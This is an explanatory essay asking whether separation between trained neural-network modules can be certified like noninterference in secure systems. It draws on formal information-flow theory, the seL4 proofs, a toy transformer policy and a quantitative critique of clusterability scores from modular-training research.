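# Can separation between trained model modules be certified like noninterference in secure systems?

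## What separated modules and noninterference are

Noninterference is a property of systems shared by several users or components. It holds from one user or component to another when nothing the first does changes what the second can see. Computer scientists defined it strictly in 1982, and engineers have since produced machine-checked proofs of versions of it for several operating-system kernels. More recently, researchers have begun to train neural networks whose internals are divided into modules meant to work independently. If a developer claims that one module cannot affect another, computer security offers a ready-made standard for judging the claim. It is much less clear how far that standard, and the methods that go with it, apply to a trained network.

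### Networks and modules

A neural network is a long calculation on lists of numbers. Its smallest piece is the unit, which takes in several numbers, combines them into one and hands that one on. The number a unit produces for a given input is its activation. A weight is the multiplier on the connection between two units. Training sets the weights, and afterwards they stay put while the activations change from input to input. Units sit in layers, each of which computes from the layer before. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, give the usual formula for a plain network of this kind. The activations x of layer l are

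x(l) = ReLU( W(l) · x(l−1) + c(l) )

where W(l) is the table of weights between the two layers, c(l) is a list of constants, and ReLU is the function that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero.

In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, every layer reads from a running vector called the residual stream and adds its own result to it. Transformers also use normalization, which rescales a vector by a statistic computed over all its entries, such as their average size, so a change in one entry shifts the others. Because all parts of the network use the residual stream and normalization, both are natural places to look for covert channels, which are paths that carry information although nobody built them for communication.

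A module, or cluster, is a named group of units or weights that someone claims computes independently of the other groups. A cross-module weight connects a unit in one module to a unit in another. Modules can be built in quite different ways. In most of their experiments, Golechha and colleagues divided a layer's units more or less arbitrarily into four equal blocks, then trained the network to shrink the cross-module weights. In GRAM, the method of *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), a module is a small extra network beside the main one inside each layer of a transformer.

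### Why anyone wants the separation

One reason to separate modules is to study a network one piece at a time. Researchers who try to explain a model's behaviour from its inner workings struggle with tangled computations and with networks that represent more features than they have units. If a network were divided into four modules that didn't affect each other, each would be a smaller problem. Golechha and colleagues say that interpreting modules in isolation is feasible only if the interaction between them is minimal. Otherwise, an account of one module that ignores the others will be wrong on the inputs where another module affects it.

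The other reason is to remove a capability without damaging the rest. A developer might want to offer some ability only to approved users, but training a separate model for each group is expensive. GRAM gives a single model a general core and several auxiliary modules. It uses gradient routing, a training method in which each example's label determines which parameters the example may update, so that material on a restricted subject changes the module for that subject. In deployment, the operator switches on the core and whichever auxiliary modules the user may have, and ablates the others so that they contribute nothing to the computation. The aim is for one set of weights to approximate five models, each trained on differently filtered data.

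These two purposes probably need different strengths of separation. A researcher can accept an explanation that is right to within one per cent. An operator who withholds a dangerous capability faces people who will search for the remaining one per cent, so near separation may be of very little use.

### The definition of 1982

*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) describes a computer as a state machine with a set of users, states and commands. One function gives the next state when a user issues a command, and another gives what each user sees in a given state. The machine starts from a fixed initial state, so a sequence w of commands, each tagged with the user who issued it, determines what any user sees at the end.

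Now take a group G of users and delete from w every command that a member of G issued. Later writers call this deletion a purge. Write out(w, u) for what user u sees after the sequence w. Then G does not interfere with u if

out(w, u) = out(purge(w, G), u) for every sequence w.

User u sees exactly what u would have seen if the members of G had done nothing. The same definition works for a set of commands instead of a set of users. Goguen and Meseguer's example is the set of commands that create, write, modify or delete a file F. If those commands do not interfere with u, and F did not exist at the start, then the system will keep telling u that F does not exist, whatever anyone has done to F since.

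The standard vocabulary of noninterference comes from its original military setting. "High" users or inputs are the secret ones, "low" users are those without clearance, and the policy is that high must not interfere with low. For networks, "source" and "observer" are easier terms. The source's influence must not spread, and the observer must not be able to detect it.

Sabelfeld and Myers (2003), in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, trace noninterference to Cohen's earlier work on "strong dependency", while Goguen and Meseguer credit Feiertag, Levitt and Robinson. In the same year as Goguen and Meseguer's paper, Rushby (1982), in *Proof of Separability*, defined isolation in a form that suits modules well. The behaviour each user perceives must be indistinguishable from that of a machine dedicated to that user alone. Goguen and Meseguer get isolation by requiring noninterference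 both into and out of the group.

Goguen and Meseguer began with what must not happen and then asked for a proof that it does not. The information-flow methods of the time began instead with a list of which parts might affect which and followed every chain of such links, leaving many cases to analyze that "actually cannot occur". The difference matters a good deal for neural networks, because almost every unit has some connection to almost every other, so a list of possible influences soon contains everything.

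### The version for programs and functions

A network in use does not look much like a machine taking commands from several users. It takes an input and computes an output. For deterministic programs Sabelfeld and Myers give a definition that fits better. Sort the program's variables into high and low. The program is secure if any two starting states that agree on the low variables lead to behaviour that the attacker cannot tell apart. For a function f(a, b) with a low input a, a high input b and an output that the observer reads, this comes down to

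f(a, b) = f(a, b′) for all a, b and b′.

Noninterference requires that equal low inputs give equal low outputs. Tschantz, Datta and colleagues (2014) proved in *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments* that a high user interferes with a low one if and only if the high inputs can have a causal effect on the low outputs while all other inputs stay fixed.

The standard counts partial leaks as violations, but it ignores how a program gets to its result. *A Semantic Approach to Secure Information Flow* (Leino and Joshi, 1997) illustrates this with small programs that have a secret variable h and a public variable k. Setting k to h squared hides the sign of h, and setting k to 1 or 0 according to the sign reveals only the sign, yet both programs are insecure. A program that copies h into k and then subtracts h from k is secure because k always ends at zero, even though the first step on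 its own would reveal h.

Deleting the source's actions and varying the source's data are also slightly different requirements. Suppose a module adds 5 to the output whatever its input is. Varying the input doesn't change the output, so the observer learns nothing about the input, but switching the module off lowers the output by 5. Someone who wants to remove a module without harming the rest therefore needs the deletion requirement. It is the stronger of the two here, because if the output is always the same with the module on or off, the module's input cannot affect the output either.

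*Noninterference specifications for secure systems*, by Nelson, Bornholt and colleagues, compares eleven formally verified systems, including the seL4 and CertiKOS kernels, and finds four kinds of specification that all go by the name "noninterference". Four of the systems satisfy the original property, which hides whether the other party acted at all. The seL4 kernel and the Ironclad applications satisfy "nonleakage", which compares runs of the same actions from two different starting states and requires the data in those states to stay hidden. The remaining five have proofs of conditions on single steps. So even in the field that invented the term, readers of a noninterference certificate need to check which property was proved.

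### Why one run is never enough

Most properties that people check in software can be checked one run at a time. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives the example "The system never writes to the network after reading a file." A system satisfies this property if no run's log contains a forbidden write. Noninterference requires comparing two runs, because a run is acceptable only if it looks the same to the low user as the run with the high commands deleted. The log of the first run alone is therefore not enough to check it.

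Clarkson and Schneider call a run's sequence of states a trace. An ordinary property is the set of traces it permits. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces, so it classifies whole systems by how their runs relate to each other. A limit on mean response time over all runs is a hyperproperty, because one slow run may be acceptable if the rest are quick. In *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, Finkbeiner (2025) classes requirements about information flow, knowledge and robustness as hyperproperties.

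Sabelfeld and Myers describe a program that shows how watching a single run can miss a leak. The program has a secret number h and a public variable l that starts at 0, and it sets l to 1 if h is odd. If h is even, the program never changes l, so a monitor that looks for secret data moving into public variables detects nothing. An observer who reads l = 0 still learns that h is even, because l would have been set to 1 if h were odd.

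Likewise, a complete record of one pass through a neural network, including every activation, shows what the source module did on that input but not what the observer would have seen had the source done something else. Two passes can refute noninterference if they differ only in the source and their outputs differ. Establishing noninterference by testing requires running every possible pass. Because equality is transitive, one can compare every setting of the source with a single baseline instead of comparing every pair, but a source with only thirty binary inputs still has about a billion settings for each value of everything else. Beyond toy sizes, a claim of noninterference has to rest on an argument about the system, because testing alone can't rule out a counterexample.

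Randomness makes the definition harder to choose. A network's pass from input to output is deterministic in theory, but language models usually pick their words by random sampling. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a system that outputs 0, 1 or the secret bit, with no rule for which. The set of possible outputs does not depend on the secret, so the system meets one reasonable policy. But a version that always outputs the secret bit stays within the permitted behaviour and reveals the secret.

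### A two-input example

Take two functions of an ordinary input a and a source b, where the observer reads only the output:

f(a, b) = a + 0.01b

g(a, b) = a + ReLU(b) − ReLU(b)

The function f violates noninterference from b to the output because, with a = 1, changing b from 0 to 3 changes the output from 1 to 1.03. One such pair of inputs is enough, even though 0.01 is small. Rounding the output to one decimal place doesn't help much. With a = 1.0495, changing b from 0 to 0.1 changes the output from 1.0495 to 1.0505, so the rounded value goes from 1.0 to 1.1.

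The function g satisfies noninterference because its output is always a, whatever the value of b. As a network, g has two units that both receive b at full strength. The output adds one unit and subtracts the other, so the two thick lines from b to the output in the wiring diagram cancel. This is the network form of Leino and Joshi's copy-and-subtract program.

The cancellation has to be exact. Suppose training had left one of the weights at 0.99, which gives g′(a, b) = a + ReLU(b) − 0.99·ReLU(b). With a = 1 the outputs are:

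| | b = −2 | b = −1 | b = 0 | b = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1 | 1.03 |
| g | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| g′ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.03 |

A tester who happened to try only negative values of b would pass g′ along with g, however many pairs the test contained.

Whether g satisfies noninterference also depends on what the observer can read. An observer who can read the two inner units sees 3 in each when b = 3 and 0 in each when b = −1, so g interferes for that observer. The arithmetic matters too. A computer that calculates a + ReLU(b) first and then subtracts, in ordinary double precision, returns 0.1 for a = 0.1 and b = 0. For a = 0.1 and b = 10²⁰ it returns 0, because the intermediate sum is too large to keep the 0.1. This program therefore violates noninterference even though the formula satisfies it. Goguen and Meseguer made the same point about operating systems, where a proof about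 the high-level design is not sufficient because someone must also verify that the code satisfies the design.

### The same word in machine learning

Golechha and colleagues list among their contributions a training penalty that "encourages the emergence of non-interference between clusters". They do not discuss the security definition or cite any work from computer security. They measure clusterability, the share of a layer's squared weights that lies inside modules. Clusterability depends on the sizes of weights, whereas noninterference is a property of pairs of runs. In the two-input example, a penalty on large cross-module weights would have little effect on the 0.01 in f, which leaks, but would strongly penalize the cancelling weights in g, which do not. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* also uses "interference" in a looser sense, for auxiliary modules that degrade performance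 when they switch on at random during training.

Both usages are acceptable. Golechha and colleagues wanted networks that are easier to interpret, and weak interaction between modules may be good enough for that purpose. But it would be wrong to read their "non-interference" as a guarantee that one module cannot affect another. The security definition requires that guarantee, and the training penalty does not provide it. It is still unsettled whether a trained network can meet the security definition, and what evidence would justify saying that it does.

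## Stating what is to be certified

"The modules are separate" can mean at least three things, and a network can satisfy one while failing the others. Suppose module B must not influence module A. The run-time claim is that B's activations don't affect A's while the network processes an input. The output claim is that an input feature handled by B doesn't affect the outputs assigned to A. The training claim is that the data meant for B didn't affect A's parameters.

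### The three claims as formulas

Each claim becomes a noninterference formula once we specify its source, its observer, what stays fixed and the cases in which it must hold.

| Claim | Source | Observer reads | Fixed | Formula | Must hold for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run-time | B's activations b | A's activations a | input x, weights | a(x, b) = a(x, b′) | all x in X; all b, b′ in V |
| Output | input feature s | outputs y assigned to A | rest of the input r, weights | y(r, s) = y(r, s′) | all such pairs of inputs in X |
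| Training | B's data D | A's parameters θ | A's data E, other training settings z | θ(E, D, z) = θ(E, D′, z) | all permitted replacements D′ |

X is the set of inputs that the certificate covers. The run-time claim also needs a set V of values that can replace B's activations. The input and the weights determine B's activations, so a second run in which only B differs requires overwriting them. If V contains just B's normal activations and zeros, the claim is about ablation. V could also contain whatever B computes on other inputs, or every list of numbers of the right length. A larger V gives a stronger claim, but with the largest V the claim may fail on values that B never produces in use. It seems wise to choose V before seeing any results.

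The feature is the hard part of the output claim to define. If the input is a form with separate fields, s can be one field and r the rest. Ordinary text has no single field that can be changed to turn a request about viruses into the same request about something else. The certifier then has to define the pairs of inputs directly, for instance with templates in which a single phrase varies, and the certificate covers only those pairs.

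For the training claim, z includes the starting weights, the random seed, the order of the examples and the number of steps. If any of these changes along with B's data, A's parameters will differ for reasons unrelated to B. *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture* (Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues, 2023) defines a related property in which the observer sees the model's output distribution instead of its parameters.

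None of these claims implies another. If A reads the feature s directly from the input and has no connection to B, the run-time claim holds but the output claim fails. The reverse is true if B passes r to A and ignores s. A developer who trains a network on all the data and then deletes every weight between the modules satisfies the run-time claim, but A may have learned everything in B's data. Which claim matters depends on the purpose. Interpreting A in isolation requires the run-time claim. An operator who withholds a capability by switching B off depends mostly on the training claim, since switching B off does not remove what the remaining parts learned from B's data.

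### When both modules use a shared part

Most modular networks have a part that both modules use, such as GRAM's general core or a transformer's residual stream. The statement to be certified must include this part as a separate domain, here called K, and specify which domains may affect which others.

In the safest arrangement, K may affect A and B, but neither may affect K. The seL4 kernel, the small central part of an operating system, treats its scheduler this way. The scheduler necessarily affects every partition because it decides when each one runs. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues (2013), in *seL4*, derived a policy under which no partition can affect the scheduler, because otherwise any partition could affect any other through it. This rule is hard to satisfy in a transformer, because modules add their results to a stream that later layers of the core read.

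If B must be allowed to write to K, and K to A, then B can reach A indirectly. Rushby (1992) studied this case in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, using the example of an encryption device. Messages enter on a "red" side and leave on a "black" side. Their bodies go through an encryption component, while their headers go through a bypass because the network needs to read them. Ordinary noninterference from red to black is too strong, since everything on the black side came from red, but permitting red to affect black is too weak because it would let plaintext go straight across. The policy is therefore intransitive, meaning that red may affect the two components and they may affect black, but red may not affect black directly.

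Rushby's definition, which builds on earlier work by Haigh and Young, changes the purge. The new purge deletes an action only if no permitted chain of later actions connects it to the observer, whereas the old one deleted all of the source's actions. It goes through the sequence backwards with a set that at first contains only the observer. If the domain that acted is permitted to affect some member of the set, the purge keeps the action and adds that domain to the set. Otherwise it deletes the action. The system is secure if the observer sees the same thing after the full sequence as after the shortened one.

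If B acts, then K, then B again, and then A looks, B's last action is removed because B may not affect A directly. K's action is kept, and K joins the set. B's earlier action is also kept, because B may affect K. So A may learn about what B did before K acted, but nothing about what B did afterwards.

This definition works less well for networks than for operating systems. In one of Rushby's examples, two domains set registers u and v to 1 and 2, an intermediary stores u + v in register x, and an observer reads x. An insecure variant lets the observer read u + v directly. If the intermediary has acted, both systems show 3. They differ only if it hasn't, when one shows 0 and the other 3. But in a neural network the core acts on every pass, so the run that would expose the direct path never occurs in normal use. A certifier can get around this by testing single layers with the core held fixed.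 If F gives A's activations in the next layer, the condition is

F(a, k, b) = F(a, k, b′) for all a, k, b and b′.

This is close to the single-step conditions from which Rushby proves security for whole sequences.

A large core can still make the guarantee nearly meaningless. Rushby notes that specifying what the mediating components must do is a separate problem, and an encryption component that forwarded plaintext would satisfy his policy. Suppose a 24-layer network has modules A and B and a wide core K, each computing every layer from the one before. The policy allows anything B computes in layers 1 to 22 to reach A's last layer through K. It forbids direct weights from B to A, but whatever those weights could have carried can arrive one layer later through K. The guarantee is therefore meaningful only if K is also limited. For example, if K can send only one of four values per forward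 pass, A receives at most two bits of information about B from that pass.

### Limiting what the observer can distinguish

Another way to weaken noninterference is to describe the observer more modestly. Mastroeni (2013), in *Abstract interpretation-based approaches to Security*, points out that the standard definition puts no restriction on the attacker's powers, which makes it extremely restrictive. Abstract noninterference replaces exact values with properties of values. If ρ is the property of the output that the observer can see, the requirement becomes

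ρ(f(a, b)) = ρ(f(a, b′)) for all a, b and b′.

Let f(a, b) = a + 2b for integers a and b. This function violates ordinary noninterference because its result depends on b. An observer who sees only whether the result is odd or even learns nothing about b, because 2b is always even. But one who sees only the sign can learn something about b, since with a = 1 the result is positive for b = 0 and negative for b = −1.

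The framework can also permit the release of some property φ of the source. The equation then has to hold only when φ(b) = φ(b′). For example, a policy might release to A whether B is processing English or French, but nothing else about the text. Such releases are normal in software too. *The Duality of Information Flow* (Gouni, Pfenning and Aldrich, 2026) gives the example of a password checker, which has to reveal whether the guess was right to be useful. The paper's type system allows such releases without weakening noninterference, with proofs mechanized in Lean. However, it applies to programs written in a suitable language, not to trained weights.

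Mastroeni separates three choices in any such policy: who observes, what the program may disclose, and where or when the observer looks. For a language model, the observer might see only the top-ranked word. A certificate based on that assumption no longer applies once the operator also shows probabilities. Even if the operator doesn't, a tiny influence from B can change the top-ranked word when two words are nearly tied. A limit on what the observer sees is easier to defend when the observer is another module, A, because A's incoming weights determine what it can read of B.

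### When proofs about parts combine

Proving something about each layer of a network is easier than proving it about all the layers at once, but two true certificates can combine into a false one. Suppose a residual stream has eight entries. One certifier proves that entries 1–4 after layer 1 don't depend on entries 5–8 before it. Another proves that entries 1–5 after layer 2 don't depend on entries 6–8 before it. Both proofs can be correct even if layer 1 copies entry 8 into entry 5 and layer 2 copies entry 5 into entry 1. Entry 8 then reaches entry 1, because the first certifier grouped entry 5 with entries 6–8 and the second grouped it with entries 1–4.

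*Modular Verification of Information Flow Security in Component-Based Systems* (Greiner, Mohr and Beckert, 2017) gives conditions that rule this out. It defines what is secret by an equivalence relation, in which two messages are equivalent if the observer must not be able to tell them apart. For example, two payment messages could be equivalent whenever their card numbers have the same last bit. If two components share no state, communicate only by messages, and are both noninterfering for the same relation, then their combination is also noninterfering for that relation. A layered network can meet the condition if every layer turns equivalent stream vectors into equivalent stream vectors under the same relation.

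They also let a certifier prove small facts about each service of a component first and combine them into one relation later, though combining them can lose information. For example, one proof might show that variable a depends only on its own earlier value, and another might show the same for b. Intersecting the two relations gives a valid specification, but it is weaker than the two separate proofs together because it also allows the program a = a + b. A relation that makes everything secret and one that makes everything public are both valid for any program, so a certifier learns nothing about a program by proving either.

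In their case study, a web shop with five components, an automatic tool found 480 such facts and the researchers proved another 21 by hand. Verifying the shop against one type of attacker took about six days, and a second type took about one day because most of the earlier work carried over. Some results carry over immediately. For example, a proof that a cashier learns at most the last four digits of a card also shows that the shop meets a policy that allows five.

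Modules that write to a common residual stream share state. *Event-based Compositional Reasoning of Information-Flow Security for Concurrent Systems* (Zhao, Sanán and colleagues, 2023) handles shared state in operating systems by adding to each part's specification what it relies on the other parts not to do and what it guarantees in return. In a network, module B might guarantee never to write to module A's entries in the stream, and the proof for A would rely on that guarantee.

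### What the seL4 certificate lists

The seL4 proof shows how much must accompany a single formula. Murray and colleagues proved information-flow security for the kernel's 8,830 lines of C, which took about 51 person-months on top of an earlier 25 person-year proof that the code matches its specification. Their threat model assumes that once the system has been set up, all software outside the kernel is malicious and working together, and that the attacker knows the kernel's code and configuration. The only secrets are the contents of other partitions.

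Murray and colleagues proved a form of nonleakage, a property von Oheimb introduced in *Information Flow Control Revisited*. If two runs start in states that agree on the scheduler's data and on every partition allowed to send information to partition p, then p's contents must match after the same number of steps. Nonleakage does not hide how many steps the other partitions took. Murray and colleagues chose it because seL4 runs partitions on a fixed timetable that everyone may know, so hiding activity was unnecessary.

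The theorem holds only for certain configurations. The access policy must fit the system's starting state, and all interrupts except the timer's must be off. The last condition closes a channel that the proof exposed. In seL4, programs reach objects through tokens called capabilities, and the kernel deletes an object when its last capability disappears. A partition could therefore delete its own capability to find out whether another partition still held one. Murray and colleagues closed this channel by requiring a spare copy of each cross-partition capability where no partition can reach it. As a result, nobody can later remove a communication link between partitions. Apart from adding a new scheduler and making one minor change, they did not change the C code but restricted how people may use it.

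A certificate must also state its assumptions. The 2013 seL4 proof assumed that the compiler, hardware, assembly code and boot code were correct, and that no device accessed memory directly. On supported processors, an automatic tool now checks the compiled code, so the compiler no longer has to be assumed correct. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* still lists about 340 lines of Arm assembly and 1,200 lines of boot code. It also lists the assumption that the hardware model captures every relevant information channel, which the developers say they know to be false. They conclude that confidentiality holds only for the channels visible in the model.

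These lists have mattered in practice. The seL4 project reports no functional correctness defects in verified code since 2009, but small defects in every class of unverified code, including hardware assumptions and boot code. It also warns that confidentiality holds between the scheduler's domains but not between arbitrary threads. Coverage also depends on the platform. Confidentiality on 64-bit Arm needed its own proof, announced in *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64*.

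Timing is the main excluded channel. One program can slow another down by changing what is in the processor's caches, even if they share no memory. Sison explains in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (2026) that preventing this requires hardware that can either divide this hidden state between programs or reset it before a switch and then wait until a fixed time. The x86 and Arm platforms that his group's colleagues evaluated lacked some of the necessary instructions, though an experimental RISC-V platform now has them. The proof is still unfinished thirteen years after the first certificate, so the certificate's users have to deal with timing by other means. In September 2026, Sison reported in *Where are we with Time Protection* that the original approach had left more than 685 breakages in the existing proofs.

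### A policy for a toy transformer

One example is a two-layer transformer that reads eight characters, alternating digits and letters, such as 3k0d7a1m. It produces ten scores for the next digit and 26 for the next letter. Module A handles digits, module B handles letters, and a core K keeps track of positions and may also read the digits. The policy lets K affect A and lets both K and A affect B, but B may not affect either of them. These permitted influences are transitive, since K may affect B directly as well as through A. Rushby proved that the intransitive and ordinary definitions of noninterference coincide in this case, so the ordinary one is enough.

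| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | One released set of weights and the program that runs it |
| Parts | A, B and K own stream entries 1–4, 5–8 and 9–12, and the units that write to them |
| Permitted influence | K to A, K to B, A to B |
| Forbidden influence | B to A, B to K |
| Inputs X | All 4,569,760,000 alternating sequences of four digits and four letters |
| Run-time claim | For every input in X, replacing B's activations in any layer with any finite 32-bit numbers leaves the activations of A and K unchanged |
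| Output claim | Two sequences with the same digits get the same ten digit scores, whatever their letters |
| Training claim | Replacing the letter-prediction examples with others, equal in number and at the same places in the order, leaves the parameters of A and K unchanged; all other data and settings stay fixed |
| Observer | Reads the activations and parameters of A and K, and the raw digit scores |
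| "Unchanged" | Identical bit for bit |
| Permitted release | The length of the sequence and which positions hold letters |
| Configuration | Each part normalizes its own entries; the program processes one sequence at a time |
| Assumptions | The processor and numerical library compute as specified; the loaded weights are the certified ones |
| Excluded channels | Response time, memory use, power use |
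| Certificate lapses if | Anyone fine-tunes or compresses the weights, or changes the numerical library |

The word "raw" in the observer's entry is essential because language models usually convert their scores into probabilities that add up to one. If this transformer did so over all 36 characters together, a higher score for the letter k would lower the probability of every digit. An observer who read the probabilities would then detect B's influence, even though no digit score had changed. The developer could convert digit and letter scores separately, or accept the flow and list it as a permitted release.

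## What a high clusterability score leaves open

The policy for the toy transformer requires A's activations to stay bit-for-bit identical whatever B does. Golechha and colleagues offer much weaker evidence of separation for their trained networks. They report a clusterability score calculated from the weights without running the network. Training can push this score close to its maximum of 1, but a network that scores 0.97 can still pass a strong signal from one module to another.

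### The score and the training

Let W be the table of weights between two layers, where W_ij connects input unit i to output unit j. Clusterability is

C = (sum of W_ij² over all i and j in the same module) / (sum of W_ij² over all i and j)

A layer without cross-module weights scores 1. A layer with k equal modules scores about 1/k if its weights are similar in size within and across modules, because 1/k of the connections lie inside modules. For example, a layer with 64 inputs, 64 outputs and four equal modules has 4,096 connections. Each module contains 16 × 16 = 256 of them, so 1,024 connections lie within modules and 3,072 run between them.

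Squaring the weights prevents positive and negative weights from canceling. An earlier workshop paper by Golechha, Cope and Schoots (2024), *Training Neural Networks for Modularity Aids Interpretability*, used unsquared weights in the same formula. If the within-module weights add up to 5 and the only cross-module weights are 3 and −3, that formula as printed gives 5/5, a perfect score. Squaring also penalizes one large weight more than several small ones.

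To make a network modular, Golechha and colleagues add clusterability to the training objective:

L = L_CE − λC

L_CE is cross-entropy, the usual measure of prediction error, and λ sets the weight given to modularity. They pick the layers to make modular, assign the units to modules and train on L, with one clusterability term for each chosen layer. Ordinary training can come first, but it made no difference to their results, so they mostly skipped it. They also tried starting from modules that a clustering algorithm had found, but the initial advantage disappeared during training, so they settled on arbitrary blocks of equal size.

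Anyone who wants to reproduce this has to settle two inconsistencies in the paper. One formula subtracts the clusterability term and another adds it. Adding is correct only if the term falls as clusterability rises. The text also gives λ as 40 while the table of settings gives 20, though this probably matters little because the results were stable over a range of λ.

### Modules in ordinary networks

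Researchers looked for modules in ordinary networks before they trained networks to have them. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) treated a network as a graph, with the absolute value of each weight as the strength of a link. They used an algorithm to split the units into 12 groups. For each group, they divided the strength of the links leaving it by the total strength of its units' links, and they added the 12 results. Complete separation gives a score of 0, and a structureless network scores about 11. Their fully connected networks scored between 10.2 and 10.4 before training.

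They then compared each trained network with copies whose weights they had shuffled in every layer. Networks trained with dropout (randomly switching off units during training) or with pruning (deleting small weights) often had better separated groups than all 50 of their shuffled copies. Large image classifiers had better separated groups than at least 99 of their 100 shuffled copies. Training therefore creates some modular structure. It seems to do so only when there is something to learn. In *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), 1,000 passes through random, unlearnable data did not increase modularity.

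A network can be more clusterable than all its shuffled copies and still be far from modular. Golechha and colleagues applied an adapted version of the same clustering method to a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The best split into two modules scored about 0.6, where chance is 0.5. For four modules in Pythia-70m, a small language model, the score was 0.2403, slightly below the chance level of 0.25.

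A network with low scores like these may still have modules, because whether one finds them depends on how one looks. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering Units in Neural Networks*, grouped units by how they respond to inputs and, separately, by how they affect outputs. The two groupings rarely agreed. Modules may also consist of directions in a layer's activations instead of sets of units. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) describes a search for separate syntax and meaning subspaces in language models. In one model, the top score for syntax was 0.33 when the search could only group single units, and 0.85 when it could rotate the activations first. *Cross-Layer Clustering for Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* groups pieces of the weights, from any layer, that matter on the same inputs. A certificate about named sets of units doesn't cover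 modules of these other kinds.

Some of Filan and colleagues' networks also scored very well because a few small groups had become disconnected from everything else, leaving almost no links between groups. Most of each network was still as interconnected as before. They discarded those networks and trained new ones. Equal blocks rule out tiny modules, but a layer with nearly all its weight in one block can still score close to 1.

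### What modular training changed

Two passes through the data, fine-tuning with the clusterability term, raised Pythia-70m's score for four modules from 0.2403 to 0.9658. A one-layer transformer learned addition modulo 113 perfectly while all of its components became completely clusterable. Golechha and colleagues also trained small image classifiers, GPT-2 small on Wikipedia text, and a Gemma model with about a billion parameters on chemistry questions. In GPT-2 small, they measured how far each layer's score could rise before predictions got worse. Except in the first layer, the limit was higher for matrices that read from the residual stream than for those that write to it.

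They then ablated modules in two ways. An "ON" intervention switches off all modules but one, to test whether that module is sufficient. An "OFF" intervention switches off a single module, to test whether it is necessary. On CIFAR-10, one module could recognize deer on its own, and the network could not recognize deer without it. Another module had the same role for trucks. The intact network recognized every class with over 95% accuracy. This was probably measured on the training images, because the network has only one small convolutional layer, and Filan and colleagues' much larger networks got 86–91% on new CIFAR-10 images.

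According to their appendix, Golechha and colleagues counted how many of GPT-2's four modules fail when left on alone. The count was mostly one or two in the modular model and often three or four in the ordinary one. The main text describes it as the number of modules that a correct prediction needs, but a count of one means that each of the other three can make the prediction alone. No module could make the correct prediction alone for about 30% of the samples in the ordinary model, compared with only about 1% in the modular one.

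So the modules of the modular GPT-2 are largely redundant. Switching one off may not remove an ability, because the others may still have it. The finding of redundancy itself depends on zeroing activations, which has its own problems as a test.

The overall conclusion in the paper's later version is that modular training does not make modules specialize more, though it does make circuits smaller. A circuit here is what remains of the network after an algorithm removes every connection that one task doesn't need. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary network's circuits had on average 61.25% more parameters than the modular network's, ranging from 33% to 90% more across classes. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the reported differences average 37.5%, and the difference for one digit was only 8.3%.

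This is a retreat from the 2024 paper. According to the workshop abstract, the modules learn "different, disjoint, and smaller circuits". Of those three claims, "smaller" has held up best. The evidence for specialization was ON and OFF results for the modular network, with no matching results for an ordinary network cut into four blocks, so nobody could tell whether the modular training had caused the differences between modules. The first version of the 2025 paper, from February, still listed specialized modules among its contributions. Golechha withdrew the 2024 preprint on 26 July 2025.

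Noninterference depends on whether circuits are disjoint, and making them smaller doesn't guarantee that. A circuit of 50 weights can cross between modules as easily as a circuit of 80. Specialization doesn't imply separation either. *CORTEX* (2026) describes a method that gives a language model shared and specialized modules while the network stays dense, with all its ordinary connections. The modules come to handle different subjects, but nothing stops them from affecting one another.

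### What 0.9658 leaves between the modules

A score of 0.9658 means that 3.42% of the squared weight lies between modules. That share looks small partly because the weights are squared. The ratio of cross-module to within-module squared weight is 0.0342/0.9658 = 0.0354, and its square root is 0.188. The cross-module part of the layer is therefore about 19% as large as the within-module part when measured by its norm (the square root of the sum of squares).

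With four equal modules, there are three times as many weights across modules as within them, so the ratio of the average squared weights is 0.0354/3 = 0.0118. The square root of this is 0.109, so a typical cross-module weight is about 11% of the size of a typical within-module weight.

Golechha and colleagues report Pythia-70m's scores for five values of k. The last two columns show the same calculation for each score, assuming the modules are equal in size.

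| Modules | Chance | Before | After two epochs | Cross-module norm as share of within-module norm | Typical cross-module weight as share of within-module weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5000 | 0.6009 | 0.9833 | 13% | 13% |
| 4 | 0.2500 | 0.2403 | 0.9658 | 19% | 11% |
| 5 | 0.2000 | 0.2109 | 0.9629 | 20% | 10% |
| 6 | 0.1667 | 0.1611 | 0.9548 | 22% | 10% |
| 8 | 0.1250 | 0.1201 | 0.9463 | 24% | 9% |

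With more modules, the cross-module weights are each a little smaller, but there are so many more of them that their total grows. This makes scores for different numbers of modules hard to compare directly.

A combined score can also hide a layer with a low score. In a model with 12 layers of equal total squared weight, an overall score of 0.9658 is compatible with 11 perfect layers and one that scores 0.59. Developers who report clusterability should report it for each layer.

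### Why the score puts no limit on the output

Clusterability is a ratio, so if every weight in a layer doubles, C stays the same but the signal between modules doubles. No value of C below 1 can therefore guarantee that B changes A's activations by less than some fixed amount. For several reasons, a high score also doesn't guarantee that B's influence on A is small compared with A's own signals.

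The cross-module weight that a high score leaves may all act in one direction. If the within-module weights in the same 64 by 64 layer have typical size 1 and random sign, their squares add up to 1,024, and a score of 0.9658 leaves about 36 for the squares of the cross-module weights. If those weights are random too, the strongest signal that B can send to A is multiplied by about 0.9. But if all 36 belongs to the connections from B to A, and these all respond to the same pattern in B's activations, that pattern is multiplied by 6, while a typical pattern in A's own inputs is multiplied by about 4. B then affects A more strongly in this direction than A typically affects itself, although none of the 256 weights from B to A needs to be larger than 0.38.

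This effect can be larger in wider layers. With 512 inputs and 512 outputs, the same score allows a multiplier of 48 for the pattern from B, compared with about 11 for a typical pattern from A.

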